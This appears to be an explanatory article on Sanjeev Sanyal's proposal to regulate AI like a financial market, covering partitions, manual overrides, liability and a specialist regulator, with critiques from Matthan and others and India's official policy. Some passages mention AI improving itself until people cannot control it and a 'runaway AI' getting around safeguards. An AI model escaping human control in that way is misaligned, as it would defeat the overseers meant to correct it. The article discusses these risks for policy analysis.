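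In February 2025 Sanyal complained that Wikipedia's editors had inserted the phrase "revisionist Hindutva history" into his entry. Hindutva is the Hindu nationalism of the governing party and its allies. Business Today's *Wikipedia under fire again* (2025) reports that he accused the editors of "circular referencing", in which somebody writes an article containing the label and an editor then cites it. The phrase dates from at least 2022, when the researcher Devika Prakash used it in an academic book chapter on how the Indian media report genetics. Sanyal offered no evidence that she or anyone else wrote it so that Wikipedia could cite it. But Prakash's passing description does not assess his books, and readers learn much less about them from it than from Visvanathan's objections.

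## How did he come to write on AI regulation, and what does he propose?

Sanyal's proposal to regulate AI somewhat like a financial market appeared in Hindustan Times on 7 November 2023. In *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sanyal and Chirag Dudani, an assistant consultant at EAC-PM, warned that AI might keep improving itself until people could no longer control it, or might bring down power grids. They thought regulators were unlikely to prevent either outcome by assessing risks in advance.

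A longer working paper followed on 30 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Complex Adaptive System Framework for AI Regulation*. Sanyal and Dudani wrote it with Pranav Sharma, a consultant on science diplomacy at the Indian National Science Academy. In a note on the second page of *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani take sole responsibility for the contents and add that neither EAC-PM nor the government endorses them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules around the world, nevertheless lists the paper as an announcement by India's central government.

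Sanyal doesn't explain in the paper why he took up AI. He may have been responding to the news, since President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety two days later. He also seems to have already had a theory to apply, since he had been describing cities, markets and history as complex adaptive systems for years. Both explanations are guesses from the order of events. The footnotes show that the authors were consulting web pages on 6 November, the day before the newspaper article came out, so the article was probably a preview of work already under way.

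### Why not sort AI by risk?

Sanyal and his co-authors argue that AI is a complex adaptive system, so a small change in one part can have large, unforeseen effects. In their example, one algorithm searches for the best settings for a facial-recognition system. If that algorithm develops unexpectedly, the facial-recognition system may turn out very different.

They conclude that ex-ante risk assessment won't work for AI. Under this approach, regulators judge how dangerous a product is before anyone uses it and regulate it accordingly. But an AI system that looks harmless at first may become dangerous later because people use it differently or connect it to something else.

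This is their main objection to the European Union, whose AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk, and leaves most alone. They fault the United States for relying on companies' voluntary promises, which nobody can enforce. They think Britain put growth ahead of public welfare by leaving AI to its existing regulators, with principles that have no legal force. They say China's secretive bureaucratic control lacks the feedback that would catch its mistakes, citing what they call the likely leak of Covid-19 from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Wuhan example is weak because scientists still dispute where the virus came from, and one of the paper's three sources for the claim is a news article about evidence that it came from an animal market.

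In arguing against risk assessment, Sanyal and his co-authors confuse two kinds of prediction. Nobody can say what AI will be able to do in ten years, and they are right to distrust rules that depend on knowing. But an official deciding whether software for screening job applicants needs more checks than a spam filter can start with a rough idea of who would get hurt, as long as the official revises it later. The AI Act allows for such revision, since the European Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses and companies must keep monitoring high-risk systems after they sell them.

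The authors themselves also propose "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level" in their section on liability, and in the introduction they call for human oversight of high-risk applications. Both seem to require a regulator to make the kind of judgement they say is impossible.

### The five principles

Their first principle is to limit what each AI system can do and what it can reach. Guardrails keep a system to its intended job and away from other decisions, such as those about nuclear weapons. Partitions between systems stop a failure in one from spreading to others, like firebreaks in a forest. The authors want partitions everywhere, however safe a system seems, and want the state to discourage an "Internet of Everything". They cite limits in finance on how much a trader may borrow or how large a position may grow.

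Partitions are the best idea in the paper, because they work without anyone having to predict which system will fail. Suppose a country has 100 AI systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If one failure brings down all the others, the chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so the country loses about 63 systems a year on average. If it divides them into ten separate groups of ten, the average loss falls to just under ten, and if it separates them all, to one.

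This calculation assumes that failures start in one place and spread, but in the outage of July 2024, an example Sanyal likes to use, each computer crashed on its own. The security company CrowdStrike had sent an update containing a small piece of faulty code to millions of Windows computers, which stopped airports and cash machines around the world. Partitions between the airports and the banks wouldn't have helped, because both were running the same software. AI has this weakness too if most applications depend on a few companies' models. Partitions alone wouldn't help there either, but buying from different suppliers and sending updates to a few customers first would.

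The second principle is that people must be able to intervene. A manual override lets an operator stop or redirect a system that behaves erratically. An authorisation chokepoint requires several qualified people to approve a high-risk action. The authors compare these controls to circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. In March 2020, for example, India's exchanges twice stopped for 45 minutes after share indices fell by 10%. Such a halt can interrupt a chain of forced sales by giving buyers time to find money.

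Chokepoints are expensive to staff. If a bank's AI makes a million decisions a day and three people each spend five minutes reviewing every decision, the bank needs more than 31,000 full-time reviewers. If only one decision in a thousand needs review, the bank needs about 31. But somebody then has to decide beforehand which decisions are dangerous enough to review, which again requires ex-ante risk assessment.

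The third principle is transparency. The authors want open licences for core algorithms, so that outsiders can inspect them, and standard factsheets on training data and known weaknesses. They also want compulsory audits, like those of listed companies. An accountant can check a company's books against its bank statements, but nobody can yet fully trace why a large neural network gave one answer rather than another, so an AI auditor would have to rely more on testing what the system does.

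The fourth is liability. The law would set out in advance what developers, operators and users are each responsible for, and would make them report failures. This is meant to give them skin in the game, or personal exposure to the losses their own decisions cause. The authors model this on company directors, who have to answer for what their company does.

This works badly when the harm is much larger than the company. Suppose a start-up worth 100 million rupees has a 1% chance of causing 10 billion rupees of damage, and could remove the danger for 20 million. The precaution would save society 100 million rupees on average, but it would save the start-up only 1 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. The owners will therefore skip the precaution unless the law also makes them buy insurance or exposes them to personal penalties. Liability also requires courts that decide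 cases in a reasonable time, and Sanyal has complained loudly that India doesn't have them.

Finally, the authors want a specialist regulator for AI, like the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversee financial markets. The regulator would monitor AI systems in real time, change its rules quickly and keep a national register of algorithms. The authors criticise Chinese secrecy, but mention that China already makes developers register their algorithms with the state. They don't say who could read India's register.

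### How far does the comparison with markets hold?

Sanyal usually defends the comparison by saying that a regulator doesn't have to know where share prices are going. According to Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025), he made this point on a podcast in July 2025 and asked why anyone should assume they can predict where AI is going.

He is right about prices, but SEBI does estimate risk. It makes traders put up a deposit when they buy shares, and sorts shares into three groups by how easily people can trade them. Deposits are larger for shares whose prices jump around. SEBI has thus drawn up risk categories in advance for a complex adaptive system, which Sanyal says can't work for AI. The categories work fairly well because the exchanges keep updating them with new prices. AI regulators have much less data, which is a reason to collect more.

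Unlike AI, markets also have prices that everyone can see, and an exchange can stop trading. No index measures how badly AI is behaving, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it to their own computers. Circuit breakers can backfire even in markets. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before it halted trading.

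Sanyal and his co-authors concede that financial markets have no parallel to AI that improves itself. This point deserves more than the half sentence they give it, since such "runaway AI" is the first danger they name in their summary. Traders constantly look for ways around the rules, but they don't become more intelligent each time they find one. A regulator who borrows a safeguard from finance has no experience of how it would hold up against a system that becomes more intelligent as it gets around the rules.

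Other researchers share the general idea. According to *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), a peer-reviewed article in *Patterns*, AI systems and their surroundings have many properties of complex systems, including cascading failures. But the article draws its lessons from fields including public health and climate change, and one of its three recommendations is to set risk thresholds that trigger action by regulators. With thresholds, officials can react to what they measure without forecasting where AI is heading, though they still have to decide what to measure and how much is too much. The science of complex systems supports Sanyal's demand for rules that adapt, but not his rejection of risk categories.

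### Matthan's objections

Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer whom the authors thank in the paper, criticised it the following month in *CAS Regulations for AI*, a piece for his column in the newspaper Mint. He called the approach "refreshingly novel" and supported the specialist regulator, but disagreed with most of the rest.

He thought partitions would be almost impossible to introduce because developers had already built AI out of shared components. A country could still isolate its power grid or its weapons, but it would have to build the AI for them from scratch. This seems too pessimistic, since two programs can share components and still run on separate machines. However, *The AI Ecosystem Is Complex and Dynamic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists "non-decomposability" among the properties of complex systems, meaning that they don't divide cleanly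 into parts. If AI is such a system, some of Sanyal's partitions won't completely separate its parts.

Matthan also doubted that anyone could assign responsibility to a single person or company, because customers combine AI services from many suppliers. Remarks Sanyal made in February 2026 suggest an answer. He said that whoever releases an algorithm for public use should be responsible, even if the data was at fault, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Secure Finance Risk-Based AI Policy for the Banking Sector* (2026). A law can impose this responsibility without anyone having to work out what caused the harm, much as it can hold a carmaker liable for a brake that somebody else made.

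It would be a heavy burden, though. In an earlier column, *Pro Innovation Regulation*, Matthan had argued that developers would shut down their work if the law made them personally liable for behaviour they couldn't foresee. Sanyal's rule also conflicts with the open licensing in his paper. A developer who published an algorithm so that others could inspect it might have to pay for whatever strangers did with it.

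Matthan's other objections concern human oversight and explanations. He wrote that people are too slow to keep up with machines and are often biased. His point about speed holds in financial markets, where circuit breakers are automatic because officials might not react in time. That makes them an odd model for a manual override.

Matthan didn't see why a patient should give up a more accurate reading of a scan because nobody could explain how the AI reached it. Sanyal said in February 2026 that if a company can't explain its AI's results, "too bad, you shut it down". Matthan's argument is stronger. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone knew how. An explanation matters more when somebody has to contest a decision, such as a loan refusal.

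### His views in 2026

Sanyal still holds the main positions of the 2024 paper, but he has become a little less critical of the United States. He now describes American regulation as a system of lawsuits, in which a company that causes a disaster may face a billion-dollar penalty. In February 2026 he said that this works better in some ways, because it gives companies a stake in preventing harm. His remaining complaint was that the punishment comes only after the damage, and he wants the law to name the responsible party beforehand.

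He also favoured compartments because he thinks AI does best on bounded problems such as chess, and he doubted that it could plan someone's career. People should use AI, he said, but "we certainly should not trust it". Compartments would also save energy. But companies increasingly sell general-purpose assistants that become more useful as customers connect them to more of their files and accounts. A regulator who wanted compartments would have to make companies give up some of that usefulness.

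Two other speakers at the same session proposed different approaches. Ajay Kumar Chaudhary, who chairs the company that runs India's main digital payments system, said that the intensity of governance should depend on risk. Murlidhar Manchala of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, favoured leniency for a first lapse if the company had put safeguards in place and investigated what went wrong. Manchala's approach would give companies more reason to report their failures, an advantage Sanyal didn't address. Sanyal wants companies to report failures and be punished for them, but a company that expects ruin has a strong reason not to report.

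In June 2026, Sanyal told a technology conference in New Delhi that strict rules alone wouldn't stop AI's mistakes and that the groups involved with AI would have to take responsibility, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). *India's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the first day's main message was that India should build "vertical" AI, made for a particular industry, rather than compete to build large general models. This fits his preference for compartments, though the speakers' reasons were mostly commercial.

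### India's official policy

The government has mostly taken a different approach from Sanyal's. India's IT ministry, which leads on technology regulation, favours a light touch, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an international think tank. Carnegie cites Sanyal's paper as evidence that others within the government want more regulation.

The ministry's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now, rather than a separate AI law. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The ministry shares Sanyal's support for human oversight, clear accountability and a database of AI incidents. Unlike him, it wants a framework for assessing risks using evidence of harm in India, and would base liability partly on the level of risk. It proposes a group to coordinate existing ministries and regulators,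 advised by a committee of experts, rather than an AI regulator like SEBI.

In their paper, Sanyal and his co-authors also thank Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines. He probably knew about their proposal, then, but the guidelines follow it only where most other countries' policies would also agree with it. Sanyal had told an audience that AI rules would come "reasonably fast", according to Outlook Business' *Need Sebi-Like Regulatory Model For Artificial Intelligence*, but the guidelines put off the binding rules he had in mind.

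India has been stricter about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). A newer rule gives online platforms 180 minutes to act. The Pioneer's opinion article *Sovereign Confusion* argues that nobody can reliably check a complex deepfake that quickly, so platforms have to let software decide and will remove satire and dissent along with the fakes. If so, the rule takes decisions away from people, contrary to Sanyal's aim of giving them more control over what AI does.
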